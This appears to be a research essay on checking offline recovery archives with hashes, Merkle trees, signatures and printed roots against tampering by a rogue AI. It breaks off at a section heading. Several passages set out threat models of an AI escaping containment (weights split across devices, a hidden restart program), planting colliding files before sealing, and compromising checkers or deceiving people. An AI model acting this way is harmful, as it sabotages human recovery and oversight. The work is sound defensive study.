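# Verifying offline recovery archives against tampering by a hostile AI

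## What is a recovery archive, and how could a hostile AI tamper with it?

A recovery archive is an offline store of software, source code, hardware designs and manuals from which people could rebuild trustworthy computing after losing trust in the machines they have. An ordinary backup restores an organisation's data, which works only if there are clean computers and software to load the data onto. A recovery archive is for cases where there aren't, so it has to include operating systems, compilers (the programs that translate source code into machine code), designs for chips and circuit boards, and instructions for using all of it.

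In the hardest case, a hostile AI has broken into a large share of the world's networked computers. People have cut networks or power to stop it, and the visible damage has slowed, but nobody knows which machines are clean or whether the AI is still running on some of them. They turn to a recovery archive that somebody prepared years earlier. Before they install anything from it, they need to know whether the AI has altered or replaced it.

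A rogue AI may survive containment, as Gruetzemacher (2026) explains in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. If it is still running, it could deceive or persuade the people trying to remove it. In another example, the AI has split its weights (the numbers that make up the model) among many consumer devices. It has also left behind a small program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when reports suggest that people are relaxing containment. People would restore computers from an archive as they relaxed containment, so they would be using the archive at about the time such an AI came back.

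*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises run by the research organisation RAND, in which participants played senior US security officials facing a cyberattack by uncontrolled AI agents. Many participants thought that current systems could be "fatally compromised" and that the country would need secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure. Their conclusion leaves open how anyone would know that the backup systems had escaped the same attack.

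Published plans for responding to a rogue AI do not address tampering with recovery archives, and no published proposal for verifying an archive against such an AI has been found. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considered nuclear electromagnetic pulses, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI tools, found none of them likely to be reliable, and did not discuss archives of clean software. The recommendations in RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) include containment measures, better security for model weights and international coordination. Gruetzemacher does cover recovery, and says that replacing all network and computing hardware would give nearly complete confidence that the threat was gone, but does not ask where clean software for the new hardware would come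 from. In Gruetzemacher's framework, "verification" means confirming that an incident is real. The related literature on attacks against AI agents also contains little about recovery. Of the 452 safeguards catalogued in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), two concerned it.

### Hashes, signatures and keys

Checking an archive relies on two tools from cryptography. One is the hash, a short, fixed-length value that a computer calculates from data of any size and that changes unpredictably when the data change. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a 64-character hash for any input. Its hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and its hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The full hashes bear no resemblance to each other, although the two words differ by a single bit in the usual encoding. The company Mystery Box published a similar demonstration with an image, in which lowering one colour value of one pixel from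 255 to 254 produced completely different hashes.

The makers of an archive calculate and record its hash when they seal it and its contents become final. Years later, someone calculates the hash again and compares it with the recorded one. Calculating a hash requires no secret, so an attacker can do it too, and the comparison is only as trustworthy as the recorded hash. An attacker who can replace both the archive and the recorded hash can make them match.

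A digital signature deals with part of that weakness. The signer generates a pair of linked numbers, keeps one (the secret key) hidden and publishes the other (the public key). The signer then calculates a third value, the signature, from the secret key and the data. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the data, but only someone with the secret key can make a matching signature. A valid signature therefore means that someone with access to the secret key signed exactly this data. It does not show whether the key's rightful owner made the signature, or whether the checker has the right public key.

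The arithmetic behind digital signatures might hold even against an adversary cleverer than any human. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater give a reason that applies to security engineering in general, which is that a superintelligent system would still operate within the limits of computation, information theory and physics. Forging a good signature should take more computation than any attacker could carry out, but this expectation rests on mathematical conjecture and doesn't extend to the computers and people involved.

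### What existing archives hold and how they check it

No existing archive was built for this scenario, but a few come close enough to compare.

The contents of GitHub's *Arctic Code Vault* are fairly close to those of a recovery archive. The vault lies 250 metres deep in the permafrost, in a decommissioned coal mine on Svalbard. GitHub, the largest host of open-source software, took a snapshot of its active public projects on 2 February 2020, and its partner Piql wrote the 21 terabytes onto 186 reels of photographic film. The snapshot is mostly source code, because GitHub left out compiled files above 100 kilobytes from all but the more popular projects. The vault also holds a "Tech Tree", which GitHub's *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed* describes as a selection of mostly human-readable works on computers and the technologies they depend on.

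GitHub's description of the vault mentions no hash or signature. *Piql. Long-term preservation technology study* (2021), by Piql employees Sabliński and Trujillo, describes the checks in the company's general process. The customer hashes each file with SHA-1, an older method, before sending it. Piql recalculates the hashes when the files arrive, divides the files into film frames, and gives each frame a simpler checksum called CRC64. After developing the film, it reads the whole reel back and compares the file hashes again. Error-correcting codes let a reader recover data from scratched or missing frames.

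These checks protect thoroughly against dust, scratches and transmission errors, but their stated aim is to prevent "unintentional changes", not deliberate ones. The file hashes sit in a table of contents on the same reel as the files, so a forger who made a substitute reel could write a matching table. CRC64 would not stop the forger either, because it uses no secret and was not designed to resist deliberate tampering. Piql also keeps the file hashes in a database, but that copy would help only if the AI had been unable to access the database.

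The nonprofit Software Heritage runs an archive that is easier to verify but less securely stored. It holds 26 billion source files and 5 billion revisions; *Source Code Archiving to the Rescue of Reproducible Deployment* (2024) reported 17 billion and 3.5 billion in early 2024. Every file, directory and revision has an identifier calculated from its content. The identifiers form a Merkle structure (hashes of hashes), so changing a file also changes the identifier of the directory that contains it. According to the specification for these identifiers, SWHID, anyone with a copy of the material can recompute them without relying on a central authority. Someone who had written down a project's identifier before the compromise could therefore test a copy from any source, even a suspect one. But the main archive is an online service, and in the scenario people may have neither a connection to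 it nor an identifier they trust.

US banks have the strictest separation of the three. Under a standard called Sheltered Harbor, participating institutions copy critical customer account data into a vault every night. The American Bankers Association's *Sheltered Harbor* describes the vault as encrypted, unchangeable and completely separate from the institution's own infrastructure, including its other backups. American Banker reports that the copies are kept at a restoration partner's premises on air-gapped storage, which has no network connection. A post from the backup vendor Veritas (2023) shows that the setup of one product asks for a private and a public signing key, which suggests that the product signs what it stores as an integrity check. Because the vaults hold account records, a bank whose computers were all suspect would still need clean computers from somewhere else before it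 could use the records.

The example archive used here holds 1 TiB (2^40 bytes, about 1.1 trillion), divided into 2^30 (1,073,741,824) chunks of 1 KiB (1,024 bytes) each. It is about a nineteenth the size of GitHub's snapshot and would fill roughly ten such reels. Piql's reader, at 24 megabytes a second, would take nearly thirteen hours to read it. An attacker who wants a hidden way into every machine rebuilt from this archive might need to alter only one chunk. If people compared a thousand randomly chosen chunks with a trusted copy, they would have less than a one in a million chance of finding the altered one. Spot checks are therefore close to useless against a careful adversary, and a hash over the entire archive is attractive because it covers every chunk.

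### Three moments at which an AI could act

**Before sealing**, the AI can tamper with the archive without access to it, by influencing something that will go in. It could do this through a contributor's account at a software project, a developer's computer, or the judgement of the people choosing the contents. GitHub announced its snapshot on 13 November 2019 and included every public project that received any change between then and 2 February 2020, so anyone could get a place in the vault by opening a public project and making one edit in that period. That rule is sensible for a cultural record but poor for an archive people would use to rebuild their machines.

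An AI could also tamper with files on the last networked computer they pass through before reaching the archive. Most of Piql's customers calculate hashes on their own equipment, then upload their files through a web application. If an AI controlled that equipment, it could alter a file before the customer hashed it, and every later hash comparison would succeed. The mine's physical isolation would not help, because the file would already have been altered when it arrived.

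**During storage**, the AI has to reach the copies themselves. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) reports experiments in which attacks corrupted the files that determine how an AI agent behaves, and the experimenters then tried to restore them. Ordinary backups were enough when the attack corrupted only those files. When it also destroyed the backups the agent could reach, only copies in protected storage survived, and these restored the files byte for byte in all eight attacks tested. The experiments used small agents on single computers, and a hostile AI with worldwide reach would have more routes to try, but keeping copies out of its reach would still protect them.

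Physical isolation is most effective at this stage. A reel of film in a sealed chamber has no port, radio or software, so an AI that can act only through networks cannot reach it. Sabliński and Trujillo go further and write that the film "cannot be hacked" and that the data on it cannot be manipulated. That is fair for a developed frame, but someone could still swap the whole reel for another. To do that, the AI would need a robot, a person it had bribed, deceived or persuaded, or a supplier who handles the reels in transit. Vermeer's scenario assumes a rogue AI with significant influence over the physical world, so robots have to be considered, and bribing a guard requires no new technology.

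Offline archives also tend to lose their isolation over time. Piql, which sells an alternative to hard drives, estimates that the drives need replacing every three to five years. Each replacement connects the archive to a working computer, which gives an attacker an opening. An archive kept on hard drives for twenty years goes through this four to six times.

**At opening**, the AI can leave the archive alone and attack the check instead. People cannot hash a terabyte by hand, so they need a checker, meaning the hardware and software that calculate the hash or test the signature. GitHub's own guide to the vault, quoted by IFLScience, warns that reading and decoding the data "will require considerable computation itself". If the AI has already compromised the checker, the screen can show a match whatever is on the film. To do this, the AI must have had access to the checking machine at some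 point, perhaps long before the crisis. Disconnecting the machine from the network before opening the archive prevents the AI from controlling it live but does not stop code already on it.

The AI does not have to compromise the checker if it can get messages to the people using it. Even if the vault is isolated, the AI could circulate a false reference hash with a plausible story about a misprint in the original. People might then accept a forged archive or reject a genuine one. Rejection could serve the AI just as well, since an archive nobody dares to use is as useless as one that has been destroyed.

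*A Digital Preservation Appliance Based on OpenBSD* offers a partial answer to the problem of the machine. It describes a computer for preserving library material that started from a write-locked floppy disk and checked the software it downloaded against hashes stored on that disk. If an intruder got in, a reboot returned the system to a known state. However, every test site had to make a new floppy before it could run a new version of the software, even to fix a security hole. A recovery archive has a more extreme version of this trade-off, because its makers cannot later correct whatever they lock in when they seal it.

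An attacker could also choose when the archive is opened. A hostile AI that had prepared a forged archive would have a reason to create the crisis that sends people to it. In American Banker, a former chief information officer of NYSE Euronext compared the premise of Sheltered Harbor to that of a film in which a hacker causes an event that forces institutions to send their data to a bunker, which is then compromised. The banks settled on many separate vaults under common minimum standards.

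### Unchanged, authentic and safe

People who ask whether an archive is "genuine" may mean any of three properties, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one as evidence for another.

A hash can test whether an archive has changed since it was sealed, provided the reference value and the checker are both trustworthy. It can detect only changes made after the hash was calculated. The National Library of Norway's *Better Late Than Never* (2024) describes adding checksums to 16 million files that had gone into its storage system without them. From then on, the library could detect a change in any of those files, but not changes made earlier, because the checksums were calculated from the files as they were at that point.

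A valid signature is evidence that the named makers produced the archive, if the public key is theirs and nobody else has used the secret key. Someone who stole the secret key could alter a chunk of the 1 TiB archive, recalculate the hash and sign the result. The signature would then be valid for an archive that the named makers had never seen.

People who open a recovery archive care most about whether it is safe to run. Hashes and signatures only compare its data with a record or a key, so they don't show what a program does when it runs. Suppose the AI put a back door in a compiler a year before the archive was sealed, and the makers hashed and signed the archive without knowing. Every chunk would be unchanged and the signature would be genuine, but the AI would control every machine rebuilt with that compiler. An unsigned copy with a few damaged letters in a manual would fail both tests,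 yet it might be perfectly safe.

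## What does a matching hash prove?

Suppose the people opening a recovery archive have a trusted hash root and a trusted checker, and the root they calculate from their copy matches the trusted one. Strictly speaking, the match doesn't prove that the archive is unchanged. SHA-256 has 2^256 possible outputs, whereas 1 TiB of storage can hold 2^(2^43) different archives, so a vast number of archives share each hash. Either the copy is identical to the one the makers sealed, or someone has found two different inputs with the same hash. How confidently people can rule out the second explanation depends partly on what the attacker could do before sealing.

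### Preimages, second preimages and collisions

Cryptographers expect a good hash function to resist three attacks. In a preimage attack, the attacker has only a hash and looks for any input that produces it. In a second-preimage attack, the attacker has an input that someone else chose, such as a sealed archive, and looks for a different input with the same hash. In a collision attack, the attacker chooses both inputs and needs only to make their hashes match.

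If the function has no flaw to exploit, an attacker can only guess. Each guess has a 1 in 2^256 chance of producing a particular SHA-256 hash, so finding a preimage or a second preimage takes about 2^256 guesses. Finding a collision takes far fewer, because any guess can match any other. A set of 2^128 guesses contains about 2^255 pairs, so the chance that at least one pair matches is roughly 40%.

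Bitcoin's miners together calculated roughly 10^21 hashes a second in 2025. At that rate, they would need about eleven billion years to calculate 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) hashes, and 2^128 times as long to find a preimage. A large quantum computer could in principle reduce the search for a preimage to about 2^128 steps, which is still far out of reach.

An AI that never influenced the archive's contents has to find a second preimage, meaning a malicious replacement with the same hash as a file the makers chose.

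An AI that got a file into the archive before sealing needs only a collision. It could prepare two versions of a device driver with the same hash, one harmless and one with a back door, and contribute the harmless one. Reviewers would read it, find nothing wrong and include it. Years later, an accomplice could replace the stored archive with a copy containing the back-doored driver, and the hash root would still match. Swapping the driver after the review keeps the back door from the reviewers, who might have found it if the AI had contributed that version at the start.

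### How MD5 and SHA-1 failed

Attackers have already obtained a signature on one file and used it for another with the same hash. Flame, an espionage program that researchers discovered on computers in the Middle East in 2012, spread partly by posing as a Windows update. Its makers had built two certificates with the same hash under MD5, an older function with a 128-bit output. One was an ordinary licensing certificate, and the other could sign software for current versions of Windows. They got Microsoft's signature on the ordinary certificate through an automated licensing service. The signature covered only the hash, so it was also valid for the other certificate.

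Researchers had published MD5 collisions in 2004, eight years before Flame was discovered, but this part of Microsoft's system still relied on MD5. When the cryptographer Marc Stevens analysed the forged certificate, he found traces of an unpublished collision method. Flame's makers had therefore done cryptanalysis that outsiders didn't know about, and a hostile AI might do the same.

SHA-1 has a 160-bit output, so a collision should take about 2^80 guesses. Cryptographers described a faster attack in 2005. In 2017, researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two PDF files with different visible content and the same SHA-1 hash. Their attack took about 2^63 calculations, roughly 100,000 times fewer than guessing.

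The two PDFs differed in only 128 bytes. Each contained both images, and the differing bytes determined which one a viewer displayed. If a program were made this way, both versions would contain the malicious code, and a careful reviewer might find it in either. In 2020, however, researchers produced a SHA-1 collision between files with different, freely chosen beginnings, which leaves less for a reviewer to find in the harmless version.

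Piql's file hashes and Software Heritage's identifiers both use SHA-1. An archive that depended on SHA-1 alone would be vulnerable to any AI that had contributed a file to it.

Attackers still have no practical way to find a second preimage for either function. *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) improved the best preimage attack on MD5, but 22 years after the first collisions, such attacks still require far too much computation to carry out. So even MD5 would still protect an archive from an AI that had never influenced its contents.

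### Building a Merkle tree

A single hash of the whole archive would detect any change but wouldn't show where it was, and people would have to read all 1 TiB before trusting any of it. A Merkle tree solves both problems.

To compute the hash root of four chunks, A, B, C and D, the archive's makers first hash each chunk. They join the hashes of A and B and hash the result, then do the same with C and D. Finally, they join those two hashes and hash them to get the root. A change to C changes C's hash, then the hash of the C–D pair, then the root.

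Someone who later wants to check C needs the chunk, the trusted root, D's hash and the hash of the A–B pair. They hash C, join the result to D's hash and hash again, then join that to the A–B hash and hash once more. If the final value equals the root, C is the chunk that the makers sealed. The hashes of D and the A–B pair are C's Merkle path. They can come from anywhere, even a suspect copy, because a false path would produce the wrong root unless the attacker had broken the hash function.

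The example archive has 2^30 chunks. Joining hashes in pairs halves their number each time, so the makers reach the root after 30 levels. A Merkle path therefore contains 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes, and checking one chunk takes 31 hash calculations. The whole tree has 2^31 − 1 hashes and takes up 64 GiB, about 6% of the size of the archive. People who urgently need a 100 MiB compiler can check only that. Once the film was in position, Piql's reader would take about four seconds to read the compiler, compared with nearly thirteen hours for the whole archive.

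The tree also helps people locate damage. If one chunk has changed, the root no longer matches. To find it, people take the two hashes just below the root from a stored copy of the tree and confirm that together they produce the trusted root. They then compare each one with the hash calculated from the damaged archive. If only the left one differs, the damage is in the left half, and they repeat the comparison one level down. After 30 rounds they have found the altered chunk. They can replace it with the same chunk from any other copy, after checking the replacement against the root.

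A hash tree gives an attacker more targets than a single hash does. An AI trying to replace any one of the 2^30 chunks would need about 2^226 guesses instead of 2^256, which is still infeasible. The tree also makes it harder to prepare two different archives with the same root hash in advance, because every chunk where they differ needs its own collision.

### Why chunks and pairs need different prefixes

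The simple tree described above has a flaw. Two joined hashes are 64 bytes long, and they are hashed in the same way as a 64-byte chunk. If the archive's format allows chunks that short, for instance at the end of a file, an AI could write two malicious chunks, join their hashes and contribute the resulting 64 bytes as a small data file. The makers would hash the file like any other chunk. Later, the AI could present an archive with the two malicious chunks below that point in the tree. The root would still match, although the AI had not found a collision in SHA-256.

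The remedy is to put a 0 byte in front of each chunk and a 1 byte in front of each pair of hashes before hashing them, so that the input for a chunk can never be the same as the input for a pair. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, uses this rule. As a further precaution, the makers can pad every chunk to exactly 1 KiB and record the number of chunks beside the root, which fixes the shape of the tree.

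### How close attackers are to breaking SHA-256

SHA-256 processes its input in blocks of 64 bytes and takes each block through 64 steps. Its working state is eight 32-bit numbers. Each step uses additions, bit rotations and logical operations to mix one more 32-bit word into that state. An attacker can freely choose the words for the first 16 steps, because they come from the block itself, but the function calculates the other 48 from those 16. Cryptanalysts measure their progress by attacking versions with fewer steps.

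Collision attacks on SHA-256 reached 31 steps in 2013 and advanced no further for twelve years. *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) then extended them to 37. The attack relies on patterns of small differences between two messages that cancel out inside the function. Researchers had previously constructed these patterns by hand, but the 2026 team wrote software to search for them.

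Attacks that people can actually run have also improved. *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256* reports a colliding pair that took 1.2 hours to find on 64 processor threads. *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) raised the practical record to 35 steps. A few days later, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps*, by an overlapping team (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), extended the theoretical record for SHA-256 to 38 steps. The 39 steps in the title are for the related function SHA-512, and the method gave no useful attack on 39 steps of SHA-256.

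Preimage attacks are much weaker. They matter here because an attacker could apply one to the hash of a sealed chunk to look for a second preimage. Wain (2026), in *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding*, found inputs for arbitrary hashes. With 19 steps, the search typically took about 20 seconds on one processor core, after a short preparation. With 20 steps, it took about eight days on a ten-core computer. Each further step would add a 32-bit condition to this method. If an attacker had to meet that condition by guessing, 21 steps would take the same computer more than 90 million years.

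| Attack on SHA-256 | Steps, out of 64 | Calculations needed | By guessing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 36 | 2^58.1 | 2^128 | Li and colleagues |
| Collision | 38 | 2^104.3 | 2^128 | Li and colleagues |
| Preimage | 20 | 2^46.6 | 2^256 | Wain |
| Preimage | 46 | 2^254.5 | 2^256 | Guo and colleagues |
| Preimage | 47 | 2^255.6 | 2^256 | Guo and colleagues |

The attack on 47 steps was part of the first theoretical advance against SHA-2 in a decade, but it takes only about a quarter less work than guessing. Someone with a large computing budget could carry out the 36-step collision attack.

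A collision attack on 38 of SHA-256's 64 steps does not make the function more than half broken, because going from 36 steps to 38 multiplies the computation needed by about 2^46, and the method stops working at 39. However, a new idea can suddenly increase the number of steps that can be attacked, as happened in 2026. The remaining 26 steps are a safety margin against collisions, but nobody knows how to estimate how many years it will last.

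### How much does AI cryptanalysis change this?

AI models are already doing some of this work. Wain spent about a month with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 Max without getting a working attack, then switched to Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini found the mathematical shortcuts, wrote the solvers and drafted the paper.

In *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used teams of AI agents to look for attacks on Keccak, the design behind the SHA-3 standard, and on hash functions built from the AES cipher. The agents produced thirteen practical results for less than $1,000 in model costs, excluding the computing time needed to run the attacks. One result was a collision in a six-round version of Keccak, which solved a public challenge that had been open for fifteen years. The agents reduced the work of finding it from about 2^80 calculations to about 2^49. They had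 given up on the problem and resumed only after a researcher falsely told them that someone had already solved it.

These results concern weakened functions. The SHA-3 challenge used fewer rounds than the full function's 24, a smaller internal state and a 160-bit output. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that Claude sped up the best attack on a seven-round version of AES by a factor of 200 to 800. The full cipher has ten rounds and remains unbroken.

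The cryptographer Aumasson predicts in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026) that language models will not break any established scheme. Many mathematical problems have a structure that a clever solver can exploit, but designers of hash functions try to remove every such pattern, leaving a long series of simple operations that interfere with one another. Almost all attacks trace how differences in the input affect the output, an approach people have been exploring for decades. Aumasson quotes Green's *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026), which similarly argues that many more hours of intelligent effort probably won't untangle something designed to be a mess.

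Aumasson made the prediction in July, before the results from Wain and from Liu and colleagues, but both are compatible with it. Liu and colleagues describe their agents' techniques as new methods within existing kinds of cryptanalysis. The prediction is less reassuring about a hostile AI, which might be more capable than any public model and would have no reason to publish what it found.

Some discovered weaknesses in cryptography are already being kept secret. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) links unpublished weaknesses to a warning from the US National Security Agency, and reports that the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, are unaffected. This is mildly good news for hashes because one of those standards, SLH-DSA, relies entirely on hash functions, and a serious preimage attack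 on SHA-256 would undermine the versions that use it.

There is more reason to lower confidence in collision resistance than in second-preimage resistance. Collision attacks broke MD5 and SHA-1, and the theoretical record for SHA-256 collisions advanced by seven steps in 2026. To substitute a different archive with the same hash, an AI with no influence on the original's contents would need a second-preimage attack far beyond any published result.

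The makers can also make planted twins much less useful. Once the contents are final, they roll a die about a hundred times to generate a random 256-bit number. They put this number in front of every chunk before hashing it and record it beside the root. Halevi and Krawczyk proposed a similar technique for digital signatures in 2006. To plant a twin that still works, an AI would have to find two files that collide once the number is added, before anyone has chosen the number. By the time it learns the number, it can no longer change the harmless file, so it needs a second preimage. The protection is lost if anyone can still edit the contents after the makers roll the die.

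### Would a second hash function help?

Random numbers don't help if SHA-256 loses its second-preimage resistance. The makers can guard against this by recording a second root calculated with a function of a different design, such as SHA3-256. A forged archive would then have to match both roots. The makers need to build a separate tree from the original chunks for each function. Hashing the SHA-256 root with SHA3-256 would add no protection, because two archives with the same SHA-256 root would also produce the same SHA3-256 value.

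The cryptographer Antoine Joux showed in 2004 that combining two 256-bit hashes gives far less protection against collisions than one 512-bit hash, for which a collision would take 2^256 guesses. His argument concerned successive blocks of a single message, but it also works for the chunks of a tree. An attacker picks 128 places in the archive and, for each place, finds two chunks with the same SHA-256 hash, which takes about 2^128 guesses per place. Choosing one of the two chunks at every place gives 2^128 different archives, all with the same SHA-256 root. There is a fair chance that two of them also share a SHA-3 root. The total work is about 2^135 guesses, only 128 times as much as for one function.

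The second root therefore adds little as long as both functions are sound, but if one fails, a forger still has to defeat the other. The makers have to record another 64 characters, and the people opening the archive have to trust another program, which seems worthwhile. However, AI models made progress against reduced versions of both SHA-256 and Keccak in the autumn of 2026, and an AI able to break one of the full functions might be able to break the other.

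### Re-hashing before a function weakens

Custodians can also replace an ageing hash function while it is still secure. RFC 4998, a 2007 internet standard for long-term electronic evidence, sets out a procedure. For a recovery archive, the custodians would check the contents against the old root, then calculate a new root from the same contents with a stronger function. They would also keep evidence that the old root existed before the new one.

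If an AI has planted a malicious twin but nobody has swapped it in yet, re-hashing with a new function makes a later swap detectable, because the two files will almost certainly have different new hashes. If the swap has already happened, the custodians will give the malicious twin a valid new hash. The National Library of Norway's checksums, which were created late, had the same limitation.

Re-hashing also carries risks. It exposes the entire archive to a working computer, as replacing hard drives does, and the custodians then have a new root to protect and distribute.

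It is harder to judge when to re-hash. Users of SHA-1 had twelve years between the first theoretical attack and the first collision, but a hostile AI that kept its methods secret would give no such warning. Re-hashing after it had attacked would be too late, because custodians could no longer be sure that a match with the old root meant the archive was unchanged. It therefore makes sense to record both roots at sealing, and to re-hash whenever custodians have to read the whole archive anyway, such as when replacing its hard drives.

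## What does a hash printed on paper add?

People need a root they can trust, but an AI that can alter an archive may also be able to alter a root stored on a networked computer. A root printed on paper is much harder for it to alter.

An AI can't change ink on a page through a network. Because the root isn't secret, the makers can give printed copies to thousands of people and institutions. Anyone can read a copy without a computer, so at least the reference value doesn't depend on suspect equipment. The root fits on one printed line, which is enough to check the example archive, even though the archive is 34 billion times larger.

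### Linked timestamping

Methods for publishing hashes in print grew out of a problem in patent law, where inventors sometimes have to prove when they first wrote down an idea. A paper laboratory notebook helps because its numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert an entry later. Digital files lack this protection. A timestamping service could sign a file's hash with the date, but a dishonest service could sign a false date.

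Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, proposed linking each certificate to the ones around it:

1. A client sends the service the hash of a document, y(n).
2. The service returns a signed certificate containing a serial number n, the time t(n), the client's identity ID(n), the hash y(n) and a link L(n) to the previous request. The link is L(n) = (t(n−1), ID(n−1), y(n−1), H(L(n−1))), where H is a hash function. Each link contains a hash of the link before it, so it depends on every earlier request.
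3. When the next request arrives, the service tells the first client who made it.
4. Anyone who later doubts the date can ask that next client for their certificate, which should contain the first client's hash. The doubter can then move on to the client after that, or work backwards through earlier ones.

To backdate a document, the service would have to insert its hash into certificates that other clients already hold, or find a collision in the hash function H. It can't give a document a future date either, because the certificate would have to include details of requests that nobody has made yet. The remaining way to cheat is for the service and its accomplices to invent an entire chain of certificates, long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger.

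Printing the service's latest link in a newspaper every week closes that gap, because an invented chain would have to lead to the printed value, which would require breaking the hash function. Haber and Stornetta later wrote in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* that the security of such a scheme depends partly on the "reliable availability of certain hash values". Old newspapers in libraries keep those values available even if the service shuts down.

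May (1994) quotes the service's developers, who planned to collect requests into hash trees, complete a tree more than once a minute and make the roots widely available. Their company, Surety, began selling the service in January 1995 and printed a weekly value among the small notices in the *New York Times*. Each customer kept the Merkle path connecting their document to the printed value. The Estonian company Guardtime later built a larger system that completes a tree every second and periodically publishes a code in newspapers, including the *Financial Times*.

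The makers of a recovery archive could use a timestamping service like this, but buying a newspaper notice and printing the archive's own root in it would be simpler. Readers could then compare the archive's root directly with the printed one. With a timestamping service, they would also need the Merkle path and software that could follow it.

### What a printed date proves

If the root of an archive matches one printed in a newspaper from March 2027, someone must have calculated that root before the newspaper was printed. Unless an attacker has found a second preimage, the archive therefore existed in exactly its present form by the issue date. Haber and Stornetta note that a document may exist for any length of time before someone timestamps it, so a timestamp is evidence only that nobody has backdated it.

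The date is most useful if the attacker appeared after the printing. Haber and Stornetta call a document "tamper-unpredictable" if nobody had the knowledge or motive to alter it until long after its creation. If developers first trained the hostile AI in 2029, a root printed in 2027 would rule out any tampering by that AI, but not tampering before sealing by an AI already active in 2027.

A printed root doesn't show who made the archive, because an attacker could seal a forged archive and buy a notice in the same issue. The makers should therefore give the date and page of their own notice wherever else they publish the root.

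Printed dates also help custodians who re-hash an archive with a new hash function. If they print the old and new roots side by side while the old function is still secure, the newspaper will later show that they made the change in time. Haber and Stornetta suggested this kind of renewal in 1991.

### Recording the root in Bitcoin

The makers could also record the root in Bitcoin's blockchain by putting it in a transaction, which a miner would include in a block. Every block has an 80-byte header containing a Merkle root of the block's transactions and the hash of the previous header. A header is valid only if its hash is below a set threshold, and finding a valid header took about 6 × 10^23 hash calculations in 2025. To backdate a root, an attacker would have to replace an old block and redo this work for every block after it.

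A blockchain has some advantages over a newspaper as a place to publish a hash. Thousands of computers around the world hold copies of the chain, and no single editor or printer can alter an entry. But people need a working computer to check the chain, which had nearly a million headers by late 2026. In 2014, the engineer Ken Shirriff worked through one step of SHA-256 with pencil and paper, and at that speed, hashing a single header would take more than a day.

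People also need a genuine copy of the chain. If they have cut their network connections, they can't compare their copy with thousands of others. An AI that controlled their only source could give them a fake chain with a much easier threshold, and they would notice only if they knew how much work to expect. The makers could print the hash of a recent header to identify the real chain, but that would mean relying on paper again. A Bitcoin record costs little and is worth adding, though it will probably be more useful once people have rebuilt a few trustworthy computers than at the start.

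### How well people compare long values

A person has to compare the printed root with one on a screen. Researchers have studied a similar task in secure messaging, where users compare "fingerprints", short values derived from the hash of a public key, to check that nobody has substituted a different key. An attacker may use a fingerprint that nearly matches the real one and hope the user misses the difference.

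Dechand, Schürmann and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Study of Textual Key-Fingerprint Representations*, recruited 1,047 people online and analysed results from 1,001 of them. Participants saw a business card beside a phone and judged whether the fingerprints on the two matched. Each person made 40 comparisons that counted, ten in each of four formats, and one in every ten was a forgery. The fingerprints were 112 bits long. The forgeries matched the real ones in 80 bits, including the first 24 and the last 24, because people tend to check the ends most carefully.

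*Can Unicorns Help Users Compare Crypto Key Fingerprints?* (Tan, Bauer and colleagues, 2017) reports a simulated attack on 661 people who were assigned different fingerprint formats and configurations. Attacks succeeded 6% of the time in the best configuration and 72% of the time in the worst. *Investigation of the Security and Usability of Visual and Verbal Public Key* (Livsey, 2023) lists results for individual text formats, which the table compares with the earlier study.

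| Format | Forgeries missed: Dechand and colleagues | Forgeries missed: Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal (digits 0–9 and letters a–f) | 10.4% | 21% |
| Decimal digits | 6.3% | 35% |
| Unrelated words | 5.8% or 8.8%, depending on the word list | 14% |
| Computer-generated sentences | 3.0% | 6% |

Sentences did best in both experiments. The results conflict on whether decimal digits are easier to compare than hexadecimal, and the rates for decimal digits differ by more than a factor of five. The fingerprints were 34 digits long in the first study and 48 in the second, and the first group may also have been more attentive.

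Longer numbers make forgeries harder to spot. In *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability* (2023), 162 people compared numbers of 20, 40 or 60 digits, arranged in groups of five. The forgeries differed from the real numbers in only one group, just after the midpoint. Participants accepted 13.2% of the 20-digit forgeries, 30.9% of the 40-digit ones and 43.5% of the 60-digit ones. Nearly a third of those who compared 60-digit numbers missed all four forgeries. Participants rejected less than 3% of identical pairs at every length.

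Of the 184 participants who finished, the researchers excluded 22 who had misjudged at least one pair of completely unrelated numbers, a sign that they weren't really looking.

People opening a recovery archive would have much more reason to be careful than online workers earning $2. Those workers typically spent about 11 seconds on a matching pair of 60-digit numbers, whereas a recovery team could spend ten minutes and have several people repeat the comparison. The team would also expect an attack, and in a pilot study Dechand and colleagues found that people caught more forgeries when forgeries were frequent. But a recovery team may be exhausted, and a 256-bit root is longer than the fingerprints in either of the two studies that report their lengths in full.

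Experience with computers doesn't guarantee success either. Livsey describes an experiment by other researchers in which 21 of 28 computer science students failed to verify a key in the messaging app Signal but believed they had succeeded. Many had misunderstood what to compare. The makers should therefore print instructions next to the root.

### Why people should compare the whole root

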